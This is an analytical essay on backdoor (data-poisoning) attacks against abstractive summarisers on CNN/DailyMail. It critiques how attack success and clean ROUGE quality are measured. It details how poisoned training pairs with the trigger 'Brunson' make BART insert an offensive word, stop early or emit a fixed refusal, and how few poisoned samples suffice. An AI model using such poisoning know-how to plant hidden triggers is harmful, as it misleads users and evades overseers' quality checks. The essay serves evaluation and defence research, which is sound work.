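# Backdoor attacks on summarisation models: measuring attack success against clean summary quality on CNN/DailyMail

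## Summarisation models, the CNN/DailyMail benchmark and the two basic measurements

In a backdoor attack, an attacker interferes with a machine-learning model's training to give it a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other feature. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers. Its backdoored network classified U.S. street signs about as accurately as a clean one, but labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs.

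A summarisation model takes a document and produces a short text. A backdoored summariser writes ordinary summaries of clean inputs, which are articles without the trigger. Given a triggered input, it produces the target output, which is a word, a sentence or a general slant that the attacker chose. Studying such an attack requires measuring how often the trigger works and how well the model summarises clean inputs. Neither measurement is a simple count, as both would be for a classifier.

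### How altered training pairs plant a backdoor

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the article, while an abstractive one writes its own. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes an abstractive summary as a compressed paraphrase of the article's main contents. An abstractive summariser is usually a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one string of words and writes another, one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word it could write next.

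The model learns from pairs, each consisting of an article and a reference summary that a person wrote. During training it receives the article and the reference summary up to some point, and the training procedure checks how much probability it gave to the word that actually follows. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, write the loss for one pair as

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t^*)$$

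where $T$ is the number of words in the reference summary and $w_t^*$ is the word at position $t$. A word to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; a word at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring the loss down over all the pairs.

Suppose an attacker has put a rare name into a few hundred of the training articles and a fixed sentence into the matching summaries. At first the model gives that sentence a very low probability, so the loss on those pairs is high and the updates make the sentence more likely. Making it more likely after every article, however, would raise the loss on the many thousands of clean pairs, whose summaries lack it. The parameters that do well on both kinds of pair are the ones that make the sentence likely only when the article contains the name. In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*,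 Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write this training objective as an ordinary loss on clean samples plus a loss on triggered samples with the attacker's output as the answer.

The poisoning rate is the share of training pairs that the attacker has altered or added. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) defines it as $p/N$, where $p$ is the number of poisoned pairs and $N$ is the total number of pairs. At a rate of 0.2%, a training set of 287,000 pairs contains about 570 poisoned pairs.

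### The CNN/DailyMail benchmark

CNN/DailyMail began as a test of reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail website. Both publishers attach a few bullet-point highlights to a story, which mostly restate parts of it in new words. The researchers made roughly a million questions by removing one named entity, such as a person or place, from a highlight. Models had to fill the gap using the article. Nallapati and colleagues later restored the missing entities and used each story's highlights, in their original order, as a reference summary of several sentences.

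The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, 13,368 validation pairs and 11,490 test pairs. Articles average 781 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and summaries average 56 tokens in 3.75 sentences. Nallapati and colleagues had reported slightly different counts, with 286,817 training pairs and 11,487 test pairs, and ran their experiments on a version that replaces names with numbered codes.

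Hermann's team drew the test articles only from April 2015, with 1,093 from CNN and 10,397 from the Daily Mail. These add up exactly to the 11,490 articles in the summarisation test set. Nine in ten test articles are therefore from the Daily Mail, compared with about seven in ten in training, so an attack success rate on the standard test set mostly measures success on Daily Mail articles. See and colleagues cut every article off after 400 tokens, so a trigger placed later would never have reached their model. Evaluators of a model with such a limit have to count triggered inputs after truncation.

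### ROUGE and BLEU

ROUGE scores a summary by the wording it shares with the reference. Let $b_n(s)$ be the collection of all $n$-word sequences in a text $s$, repeats included. For a summary $s$ and a reference $r$, the definitions that Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, give come to

$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{2\,|b_n(s)\cap b_n(r)|}{|b_n(s)|+|b_n(r)|}\qquad\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\,|\mathrm{LCS}(s,r)|}{|s|+|r|}$$

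ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. LCS is the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each formula is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the summary that matches the reference) with recall (the share of the reference that the summary covers). Nallapati and colleagues preferred F1 because recall alone favours long summaries.

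In an invented example, the reference is "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" and the summary is "The council shut the bridge on Monday". The reference has eight words, the summary has seven, and they share six ("the" twice, "council", "bridge", "on" and "Monday"). So ROUGE-1 is 2 × 6 / (8 + 7) = 0.80, or 80 on the scale of 0 to 100 that most papers use. The shared words are in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 80. The reference has seven pairs of adjacent words and the summary has six, but only "the council", "bridge on" and "on Monday" match, so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 3 / (7 + 6) ≈ 0.46, or 46.

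Scores on real articles are much lower. The best model of See and colleagues reached 39.53 on ROUGE-1, 17.28 on ROUGE-2 and 36.38 on ROUGE-L, and copying an article's first three sentences did slightly better, at 40.34, 17.70 and 36.57. The same copying rule had scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1 in earlier work on the version of the dataset with coded names, so a difference of a point between two papers may come from the data alone. The clean-quality change measures an attack's effect as the backdoored model's score on clean inputs minus that of an unpoisoned model trained the same way. Chen and colleagues report this difference as ΔROUGE. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) also relies on relative changes, on the grounds that ROUGE does not capture what a text means.

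BLEU comes from machine translation, and some backdoor experiments use it because they attack translators or other text generators. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes it as a precision score multiplied by a penalty for brevity. In the standard form,

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\,e^{\,1-|r|/|s|}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU has no recall term, so the penalty is what stops a system from scoring well with a few safe words. For the bridge summary the four precisions are 6/7, 3/6, 1/5 and 0/4, and the zero makes the whole product zero. Single sentences often come out like this, which is one reason to pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the score.

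### Success and accuracy for a classifier

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a network on 10,000 film reviews to tell positive from negative. They poisoned it at a rate of 1% by adding 100 negative reviews that contained a trigger sentence and were labelled "positive". To test the attack, they inserted the trigger into held-out negative reviews, 300 for each trigger sentence. The network labelled 95.47% of these reviews positive when the trigger was fifteen words long, and 81.96% when it was five words long. The network poisoned with the fifteen-word trigger classified 84.37% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 84.50% for an unpoisoned network.

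The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that receive their true label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) computes ASR only on items whose true label differs from the target, a condition that Dai and Chen's test also met. This excludes cases such as a positive review classified as positive, which are not evidence of a backdoor.

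Even with that condition, an unpoisoned network has an ASR above zero. An unpoisoned network with 84.5% accuracy gets 15.5% of reviews wrong, and if its mistakes fall evenly on both classes, it already labels about 15 in every 100 negative reviews positive. Dai and Chen do not report an ASR for their unpoisoned network. This omission matters little for a result of 95%, but more for their weakest setting, a five-word trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where ASR was 57.52%.

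### What changes when the output is a summary

Researchers still use the classifier definitions for models that generate text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines ASR as the share of triggered inputs that produce a successful output, and clean accuracy as the share of clean inputs that the model predicts correctly. Applying these definitions to summaries first requires criteria for a "successful" output and a "correct" one.

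A news article has no single correct summary, so evaluations of summarisers replace clean accuracy, the share of right answers, with average ROUGE, which measures how closely the summaries resemble the references. A good summary can still score zero if it shares no words with the reference. See and colleagues give the example of "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a summary of a CNN investigation into people-smuggling.

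Attack success is harder to define, because the attacker may control only part of a summary. If the target output is a fixed sentence, one triggered summary might contain only that sentence, another might add it to the end of an accurate account of the article, and a third might reproduce it with one word changed. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output contains the chosen keyword or sentence, so the first two summaries are equal successes and the third is a failure, though a reader might find the third just as damaging. If the target is a property such as a favourable tone, there is no string to search for, so the researcher has to choose a scoring tool and perhaps a cut-off.

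The target output can also turn up honestly. If the attacker's target word is the name of a car maker, any decent summary of an article about that company will contain it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with this by subtraction, in a test of models trained to insert names such as Tesla or Starbucks into their answers. Let $f^{\text{trig}}$ and $f^{\text{no-trig}}$ be the frequency of the name in the poisoned model's output with and without the trigger, and $f^{\text{clean}}$ its frequency in the output of a model with the same configuration and clean training data. The two scores are

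$$\text{AS}=f^{\text{trig}}-f^{\text{clean}}\qquad\qquad \text{SS}=1-\left|f^{\text{no-trig}}-f^{\text{clean}}\right|$$

If the frequencies were, for example, 60%, 7% and 5%, attack success (AS) would be 0.55 and the stealth score (SS) would be 0.98. The ordinary attack success rate (ASR) would be 60%, including five percentage points that the unpoisoned model would have produced anyway.

A full evaluation of a backdoored summariser needs both clean and attacked inputs, so *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) keeps a test set of each. A researcher can check each set for the target output and score the quality of the text, which gives four numbers.

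| | Is the target output there? | How good is the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | Attack success rate | ROUGE or BLEU on triggered inputs |
| Clean inputs | False activation rate | ROUGE or BLEU on clean inputs, and its change from an unpoisoned model |

The false activation rate is the share of clean inputs on which the target output appears. Papers also call it false trigger rate, false positive rate or C-Target Match. A high ASR can be misleading without it, because a model that ended every summary with the attacker's word would have an ASR of 100% even though the trigger had no effect. Clean ROUGE would also barely change. For example, a 56-word summary that shares 22 words with a 56-word reference has a ROUGE-1 of 39.3, and one extra word at the end lowers that to 38.9.

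Measuring summary quality on triggered inputs distinguishes a model that inserts one word into an otherwise sound summary from one that discards the summary. The attacker's additions lower the ROUGE score against the publisher's highlights but raise it against the attacker's intended summary, where ROUGE becomes another measure of attack success. A ROUGE score on triggered inputs therefore means little unless the paper states which reference it used.

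### Attackers who alter data and attackers who control training

Gu and colleagues consider a user who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a finished one. The attacker may add training samples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the model's parameters by hand. The user's only protection is to check that the model reaches a minimum accuracy on a held-out validation set, so the attacker must make sure it does. For a summariser, the user would require a minimum ROUGE score instead. If the validation articles do not contain the trigger, reaching that score is no evidence that the model is free of a backdoor.

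Dai and Chen assume a weaker attacker, who can add samples to the training data but cannot alter the training process or the final model. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption and call it more realistic. That seems right for an organisation that trains its own summariser on text from the web. Zhao and colleagues note that many users now rely on open-source models or hand the whole training process to a third party, and for them the assumption is less obviously realistic.

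How to read the four numbers depends on whether the attacker controls training or only supplies data. An attacker who controls training can measure ROUGE before releasing the model and keep adjusting until clean quality looks normal. An attacker who only supplies data has to accept the result of the victim's training run, so a small change in clean quality is a stronger result in that setting. The poisoning rate also matters mainly to the attacker who supplies data, because somebody might notice each added pair. An attacker who runs the training can poison as many pairs as necessary without anyone else seeing them.

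## Forcing a chosen word, an early stop or a fixed sentence into CNN/DailyMail summaries

An attack is easiest to score when a program can search the output for whatever the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues tried three such targets on CNN/DailyMail, each with the surname Brunson as the trigger: an offensive word, the marker that ends a summary, and a fixed sentence. They measured success differently for each target, so the three sets of results are not directly comparable.

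The researchers attacked two versions of BART, a sequence-to-sequence model that Facebook had pretrained on general English text. BART-base has about 140 million parameters and BART-large about 400 million. Training either one from scratch would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned the pretrained models for 20,000 updates on CNN/DailyMail with the poisoned pairs mixed in.

### Forcing one word into the summary

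For the one-word attack, Chen and colleagues looked for training pairs whose article and reference summary share a name, such as Jack or Henry. They replaced the name with Brunson in the article and with the offensive word in the summary. The altered article stays grammatical, and a filter that looks for out-of-place words caught very few of the triggers. They counted how often the offensive word appeared anywhere in the output, both on benchmark news articles and on a separate set of 1,000 tweets.

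| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | ASR, news | ASR, tweets | ROUGE-1, clean | ROUGE-2, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | none | 0 | not reported | not reported | 42.95 | 20.81 |
| | 0.02% | 57 | 61.2% | 35.9% | 42.90 | 20.78 |
| | 0.1% | 287 | 73.6% | 47.3% | 42.86 | 20.79 |
| | 0.2% | 574 | 90.3% | 83.1% | 42.82 | 20.76 |
| BART-base | none | 0 | not reported | not reported | 39.38 | 18.45 |
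| | 0.02% | 57 | 60.5% | 30.1% | 39.34 | 18.38 |
| | 0.1% | 287 | 74.7% | 65.9% | 39.33 | 18.37 |
| | 0.2% | 574 | 90.1% | 80.7% | 39.30 | 18.35 |

The missing ASR for the unpoisoned models matters little here, because a news summary would almost never contain the chosen word by chance. On news articles, the two models' ASRs differ by at most about a point at every poisoning rate. ASR rises much more slowly than the poisoning rate, although Chen and colleagues describe the two as proportional. Ten times as many poisoned pairs raised BART-large's ASR by about half, from 61.2% to 90.3%.

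Chen and colleagues write that they need a poisoning rate about ten times lower than earlier attacks on text classifiers, citing the 1% that Dai and Chen used. But that 1% was only 100 film reviews, and BART needed nearly six times as many poisoned examples to pass 90%.

An attacker who can only supply training data may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When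 they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

The BART experiments all used a training set of the same size, so they cannot show whether attack success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the training set. If it depends on the number for summarisers too, the same 574 poisoned pairs would work about as well in a training set ten times larger, where the poisoning rate would be 0.02%. The table's 0.02% rows would then be a poor guide, because they suggest an ASR of about 61% instead of 90%.

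### Clean quality after the one-word attack

The largest fall in ROUGE-1 is 0.13 points, for BART-large at the highest poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues report only one result for each setting and don't show how much scores vary between identical training runs, so readers can't judge a change that small. The ROUGE-2 changes for BART-large are smaller, at 0.02 to 0.05 points, and do not grow steadily with the poisoning rate. For BART-base, they range from 0.07 to 0.10 points.

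The researchers leave out ROUGE-L, the third score that summarisation papers usually report. It would probably have added little for a one-word target, since a single wrong word lowers ROUGE-L about as much as ROUGE-1, but leaving it out makes the models harder to compare with other summarisers. Unpoisoned BART-base is an odd case because it scores about a point lower on ROUGE-1 than See and colleagues did by copying the first three sentences of each article, but 0.75 points higher on ROUGE-2.

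Chen and colleagues also attacked translators from English into German and Czech, again with Brunson as the trigger and an insult as the target word. BLEU on clean inputs fell by no more than 0.15 points in any of these experiments. The paper's list of baselines seems to swap two of the unpoisoned BLEU scores. It gives 24.06 for the English–Czech Transformer and 23.34 for an older convolutional network that translates into German, but the reported drops add up only if the two scores are exchanged. For summarisation, each poisoned score plus its reported drop equals the unpoisoned score exactly.

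### What the tweets can tell us about news

Chen and colleagues found only 120 articles in the benchmark's test set into which they could substitute the name "Brunson" as they had in training. They also worried that substitution always gives the trigger the same grammatical role, whereas its role varies in real text. So they collected 1,000 tweets that already contained the name and needed no editing to trigger the backdoor. In their examples, the name refers to a basketball player, an actress and a heating and cooling business, and it appears at the start, middle and end of sentences.

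For BART-large, the attack success rate was 25 points lower on tweets than on news at the 0.02% poisoning rate and 26 points lower at 0.1%, but only 7 points lower at 0.2%. For BART-base, the gap shrank sooner, from 30 points at 0.02% to 9 at 0.1%. A backdoor that works on most suitable news articles can therefore fail on most tweets, at least when the attacker has planted few examples.

It is less clear why the tweets were harder. They averaged about 22 words, so a summariser that had learned to write 56-token summaries had nothing to condense. But the trigger is always near the start of a tweet and makes up a much larger part of it, both of which might be expected to help the attacker.

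The results for translation models suggest that tweets are not inherently harder to attack. With an English–German Transformer trained from scratch, the attack succeeded nearly as often on tweets as on benchmark sentences at the lowest poisoning rate (88.3% against 90.3%), and slightly more often at 0.1% (93.5% against 92.5%). When the researchers instead trained a model on clean data and then fine-tuned it, ASR on tweets was well below the benchmark at 0.02% (17.3% against 31.3%) but above it at 0.2% (84.7% against 76.5%). BART was also fine-tuned, and its gap narrowed too as the rate rose. Perhaps a model fine-tuned on few poisoned pairs learns to respond to the name only in contexts like those pairs, but the convolutional translation model trained from scratch also had a large gap (54.7% against 82.6% at the lowest rate).

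Chen and colleagues chose tweets with translation in mind, imagining a German speaker who wants to read English posts. For a news summariser, the tweets are evidence that the backdoor survives natural wording, but they don't show whether a name would still trigger it in the thirtieth paragraph of a long report. They also don't show how good the summary is around the offensive word, because tweets have no reference summaries for computing ROUGE.

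The 120 benchmark articles are not typical news either. If the researchers chose them by the same rule as the training pairs, the name that Brunson replaced also appears in each article's reference summary, so it belongs to someone a good summary would mention. Many real articles name a person once in passing, and their highlights leave that person out. In training, the offensive word replaced the person's name, so a summary that never mentions the person may have no place for it. ASR on such articles would probably be below 90%. Some of the attack's failures on the benchmark may also be summaries that leave the person out, and counting how often an unpoisoned BART names the person in these 120 summaries would help to check this.

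### How precise is 90.3%?

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report a headline ASR of over 90% "on multiple datasets and models". On CNN/DailyMail, both BART models exceed 90% for the one-word target, by 0.3 and 0.1 points, but only at the highest poisoning rate and on the benchmark articles. With 120 articles, each one accounts for 0.83 points of ASR, so one more failure could have put either model below 90%.

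A confidence interval shows how far the true rate might plausibly be from the measured one. The textbook interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. It works badly for rates near 0% or 100% on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 items and found that textbook intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval.

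*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports the choice of Wilson intervals. In its tests, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every test size from 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, did so 69% of the time at 15 items and 91% at 100.

For a measured rate $\hat\theta$ on $N$ items, the Wilson interval contains every true rate $\theta$ that would put $\hat\theta$ within $z$ standard errors of it, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/N}$. The textbook interval calculates the standard error from the measured rate instead, so it shrinks to nothing when every item succeeds or every item fails. Solving for $\theta$ gives a quadratic equation, and Bowyer and colleagues write its two solutions as

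$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\;\pm\;\frac{\frac{z}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}$$

With $\hat\theta=0.903$, $N=120$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the centre is 0.890 and the half-width is 0.054. The interval runs from 83.7% to 94.4%, so the true ASR could be several points below the headline figure. For the lower poisoning rates, the same calculation gives 52% to 69% at 0.02% and 65% to 81% at 0.1%. Those two intervals overlap, and the one for 0.2% lies above both. The tweet result of 83.1% has a narrower interval, 80.7% to 85.3%, because there are 1,000 tweets.

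However, 120 may not be the right denominator. With 120 articles, 108 successes would give an ASR of 90.0% and 109 would give 90.8%, so no whole number of successes gives 90.3%. The same is true of the other five news results in the table. No single smaller test set could produce 61.2%, 73.6% and 90.3% after rounding. The figures could be averages over several runs or several placements of the name, or they could come from a larger set of articles. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them.

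The precision depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the researchers put the trigger into all 11,490 test articles, the interval around 90.3% would be about one percentage point wide. If they tried several placements in the same 120 articles, it would stay close to the wider interval, because the formula assumes independent items and results from the same article tend to agree.

Even a correct interval accounts only for which articles happened to be in the test set. Training again on the same pairs in a different random order might produce a stronger or weaker backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 pretraining configurations three times for this reason, and plotted the median of five runs for each fine-tuning setting. Without repeated runs of BART, the difference between 90.3% for the large model and 90.1% for the small one is hard to interpret.

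### Making the summary stop early

A summariser produces an end marker when it has finished, and the software discards anything after it. Chen and colleagues made this marker the target in a second attack, using BART-large and a poisoning rate of 0.2%. A successful attack cuts the summary short, so there is no offensive word to search for. Every finished summary contains the marker, so a containment test would score the attack at 100% whether or not it worked.

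The researchers therefore defined an exact end-of-sequence measure. An attack succeeds only when the end-of-sequence marker is at the same position in the output as the trigger is in the input. For example, if the trigger name is at position 2, counting from 0, the output must stop after two words. They report this score for English–German translation, but give only summary lengths for CNN/DailyMail.

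| Position of the trigger | Mean summary length, CNN/DailyMail | Median summary length, CNN/DailyMail | Median translation length, benchmark | Exact stops, translation benchmark | Exact stops, translated tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.18 | 41 | 12 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 12.39 | 9 | 1 | 56.7% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 14.87 | 12 | 2 | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 21.43 | 17 | 3 | 41.3% | 53.2% |
| Random | 26.71 | 22 | 9 | 31.0% | not reported |

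Without the trigger, summaries averaged 54.77 words. A trigger at position 1 cut that by 77%, and one at a random position cut it by about half. At position 0, the first word, the cut was only 21%, which is surprising because moving the name just one word later shortened the average summary by another 31 words. An exact stop at position 0 would mean an empty output, and the translator never produced one. The paper does not explain the pattern.

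The exact measure suits translation, where the start of the output usually corresponds to the start of the input. In the translation benchmark, triggers at positions 1, 2 and 3 gave median outputs of one, two and three words. The CNN/DailyMail medians for the same positions were 9, 12 and 17 words. At least half of the summaries at each position therefore ran well past the trigger's position, so no exact score could have been higher than 50%.

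The exact measure would be even less useful if the trigger came later in the article. In an article of average length, only about 7% of positions are early enough for an ordinary 55-word summary to stop at the matching place. A backdoor that cut every summary to ten words could score close to zero on this measure.

Mean length describes the damage better, but it is not a success rate. A mean of 26.71 words could come from summaries that all lose half their text, or from a mix of one-line fragments and unaffected summaries. To get an ASR, a researcher would have to choose a cut-off, such as counting the attack as successful when a summary is less than half as long as the one the same model writes for the same article without the trigger.

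Chen and colleagues give no ROUGE scores for the shortened summaries, but length limits how high those scores could be. A 12-word summary whose words all matched a 56-word reference would have a ROUGE-1 of 2 × 12 / (12 + 56) = 0.35, or 35. That is about eight points below BART-large's normal average, and a real 12-word fragment would score much lower. A 43-word summary could score up to 87, so length is almost no guide to the quality of the summaries with the trigger at position 0.

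### Forcing a fixed sentence

In the third attack, the target output for summarisation was "I cannot summarize the provided texts." The poisoning rate was again 0.2%. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model often writes other words before or after the target sentence, so they again checked whether the output contained the target rather than matched it exactly.

They present the CNN/DailyMail results in a chart comparing several ways of constructing the poisoned examples, and discuss it alongside a table of translation percentages. They found that, on all the test sets, the name worked best as a trigger when the poisoned examples had paired it with a random word in front. In translation, ASR depended heavily on this choice and on the trigger's position. With the best construction, ASR was 99.5% when the name came first in the sentence, 88.5% when it came second, 46.0% at a random position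 and 28.5% at the end. On tweets it was 53.3%. With the name alone in the poisoned examples, ASR was 39.0% in first position and 7.0% on tweets.

(The paper's discussion gives 46.0% as the result for the end of the sentence, but its table has that figure under random positions.)

The position that worked best for the fixed sentence worked worst for the early stop. A single ASR for "the Brunson trigger" or an average over positions would hide this. The denominator is again unclear for the translation percentages. All the benchmark figures for the fixed sentence are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test set of 200 sentences, but the paper counts only 91 eligible sentences in the translation benchmark.

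Containment is a generous test for a whole sentence. Take an invented summary of a triggered article:

> The council closed the old bridge on Monday. I cannot summarize the provided texts. Repairs will take six weeks.

This output is a success under containment because it includes the target sentence word for word, but a failure under exact match, which requires the output to be the target sentence and nothing else. A reader would find the middle sentence strange but would still learn about the bridge. Exact match is the better test if the attacker wanted to deny people their summaries, and containment is better if the attacker wanted to put a particular message in front of readers.

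Neither test gives partial credit. "I cannot summarize the provided document" fails both, but it would score higher than the bridge summary on ROUGE-1 against the target sentence. It shares five of its six words with the target and scores 83. The bridge summary contains all six target words but is 19 words long, so it scores 2 × 6 / (19 + 6) = 0.48, or 48.

The gap between containment and exact match may be wide for news. Chen and colleagues found that their translator tended to produce only the target sentence when the input was short, but to place it within a longer translation when the input was long. In one case it wrote the target sentence twice, and in another it added a basketball team's name after it. CNN/DailyMail articles are far longer than any of the translation inputs, so a summariser might often mix the refusal with real content. ROUGE on triggered inputs would help show how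 much of the real summary survives, but the paper does not report it for any of the three attacks.

### The missing count on clean inputs

None of the CNN/DailyMail experiments includes a false activation rate. An unpoisoned BART would hardly ever write the offensive word or the refusal, but a poisoned one might do so without the trigger, for instance when summarising an article about somebody with a similar surname. These errors might have little effect on clean ROUGE.

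The translation experiments give some reason to check whether the attacker's chosen text also appears when the trigger is absent. In one unsuccessful variant, no poisoned pair contained both the trigger and the insult. The model translated "Brunson" as an ordinary pronoun and put the insult into its translation of "I will invite him to our party", a sentence without the trigger. Chen and colleagues present this as a failed attack and do not count how often it happened.

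Another experiment tested whether the backdoor spreads to similar words. When the German translation model was trained with Brunson as the only trigger, other words ending in "-son" did not activate the backdoor. When it was trained with three names that share the ending, 12 new words did, and more poisoned examples raised that number to as many as 58. Average ASR over all the triggers fell from 90.3% with one name to 79.9% with 58 new words, while BLEU stayed within 0.09 points of the unpoisoned model. Chen and colleagues count the new words as extra triggers, which an attacker might welcome, but the activations they cause are false ones if a clean input is any input without one of the three chosen names.

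Besides clean accuracy, Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, which measures this kind of spread. It is the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. A comparable test for the BART models would use articles about people called Bronson or Branson.

Measuring the basic false activation rate would have needed no new experiment. The researchers had already generated summaries of clean test articles to calculate clean ROUGE, and they could have searched those for the offensive word or the refusal. The large test set would also have made the estimate more precise. If none of 120 clean summaries contained the target, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the false activation rate would be 3.1%, compared with 0.03% if none of 11,490 did.

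## What a small change in ROUGE can and cannot show

In the one-word attack, no poisoned BART model lost more than 0.13 points of ROUGE-1 on clean articles. With a drop this small, comparing ROUGE scores on clean articles would not reveal the backdoor. This does not show that the backdoor is undetectable without knowing the trigger, because ROUGE is an average over thousands of summaries and measures only the wording they share with a reference.

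Other checks may find a backdoor that barely changes ROUGE. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, fine-tuned language models to write a much longer summary than the user requested whenever a phrase such as "Tell me seriously" came before the instruction. They altered 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. On clean CNN/DailyMail inputs, one poisoned version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 35.4 on ROUGE-L, compared with 35.2 for the unpoisoned version. But its clean summaries were 12% longer on average, which anyone with both models could have found by counting words. Li and colleagues also built a detector that searches a finished model for phrases that lengthen its output. They report that it reliably detected the backdoors and recovered the triggers without access to the training data.

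### How an average hides bad summaries

Suppose that a share $q$ of the clean summaries each lose $d$ points, and the rest keep their scores. Over $N$ articles the losses add up to $qN \times d$ points, and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{fall in mean ROUGE} = q \times d$$

Unpoisoned BART-large averaged 42.95 on ROUGE-1. A drop of 0.13 across 11,490 test articles adds up to about 1,494 points, the same loss as if about 35 average summaries fell to zero and the rest kept their scores. At that rate, a publisher who ran the model on 1,000 articles a day would print about three worthless summaries daily.

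The attacker's word can also appear in clean summaries that remain useful. If a 55-word summary shares 24 words with a 55-word reference, adding one unwanted word lowers its ROUGE-1 from 43.6, which is close to BART-large's average, to 43.2. So even a false activation rate of 100% could lower ROUGE-1 by only about 0.4 points.

The score falls by the same amount whether the extra word is an insult, "also" or "not", although "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence. For similar reasons, a change in a summary's sentiment may have little effect on ROUGE. Replacing one of the 24 shared words with the unwanted word lowers ROUGE-1 by 1.8 points, but replacing a word that was not in the reference leaves it unchanged.

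A drop of 0.13 points fits any of these cases:

| Effect on each affected summary | Points lost per summary | Summaries affected | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 42.95 to zero | 42.95 | 35 | 0.3% |
| Becomes much worse | 10 | 149 | 1.3% |
| Has an unwanted word in place of a shared one | 1.8 | about 820 | 7% |
| Gains one unwanted word | 0.39 | about 3,800 | 33% |
| Becomes very slightly worse | 0.13 | 11,490 | 100% |

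In Chen and colleagues' training data, the offensive word replaced a person's name. If the word leaked into summaries of clean inputs, it would probably also replace a name, and names often appear in the reference summary. The third row may therefore be the most realistic of the leak cases, but there is no evidence that such a leak happened.

A mean fall of 0.13 points also limits how many summaries can have become much worse. If no summary improved, at most 1.3% can have lost ten points or more. In practice the share could be higher, because any two training runs produce some better and some worse summaries, and the gains offset the losses. If half the summaries gained one point each, the other half could lose 1.26 points each and the mean would fall by only 0.13.

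Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the change in ROUGE for each article. They already have the scores, so they could count the articles that lost more than, say, 20 points and read those summaries. Retraining an unpoisoned model would also produce some large losses, so they would need the same count for that retrained model as a comparison.

### When two ROUGE scores count as equal

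The 0.13-point drop that Chen and colleagues report could be partly or wholly due to chance, including chance in which articles were selected for testing. A paired bootstrap test accounts for this source of chance. Koehn proposed the test for machine translation in 2004, and *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes it.

For the BART models, the researcher would score both models on every test article and subtract one score from the other, which gives 11,490 differences. A program then draws 11,490 differences at random from this list, putting each one back after drawing it, so some come up several times and others not at all. It takes their mean and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the means form a confidence interval, and if the interval excludes zero, the difference between the models is statistically significant. Subtracting article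 by article cancels out the shared difficulty of articles that are hard for any summariser.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) explains a related method, the permutation test. The test repeatedly swaps the two models' results on randomly chosen articles and counts how often the shuffled difference is larger than the real one. If that rarely happens, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real difference.

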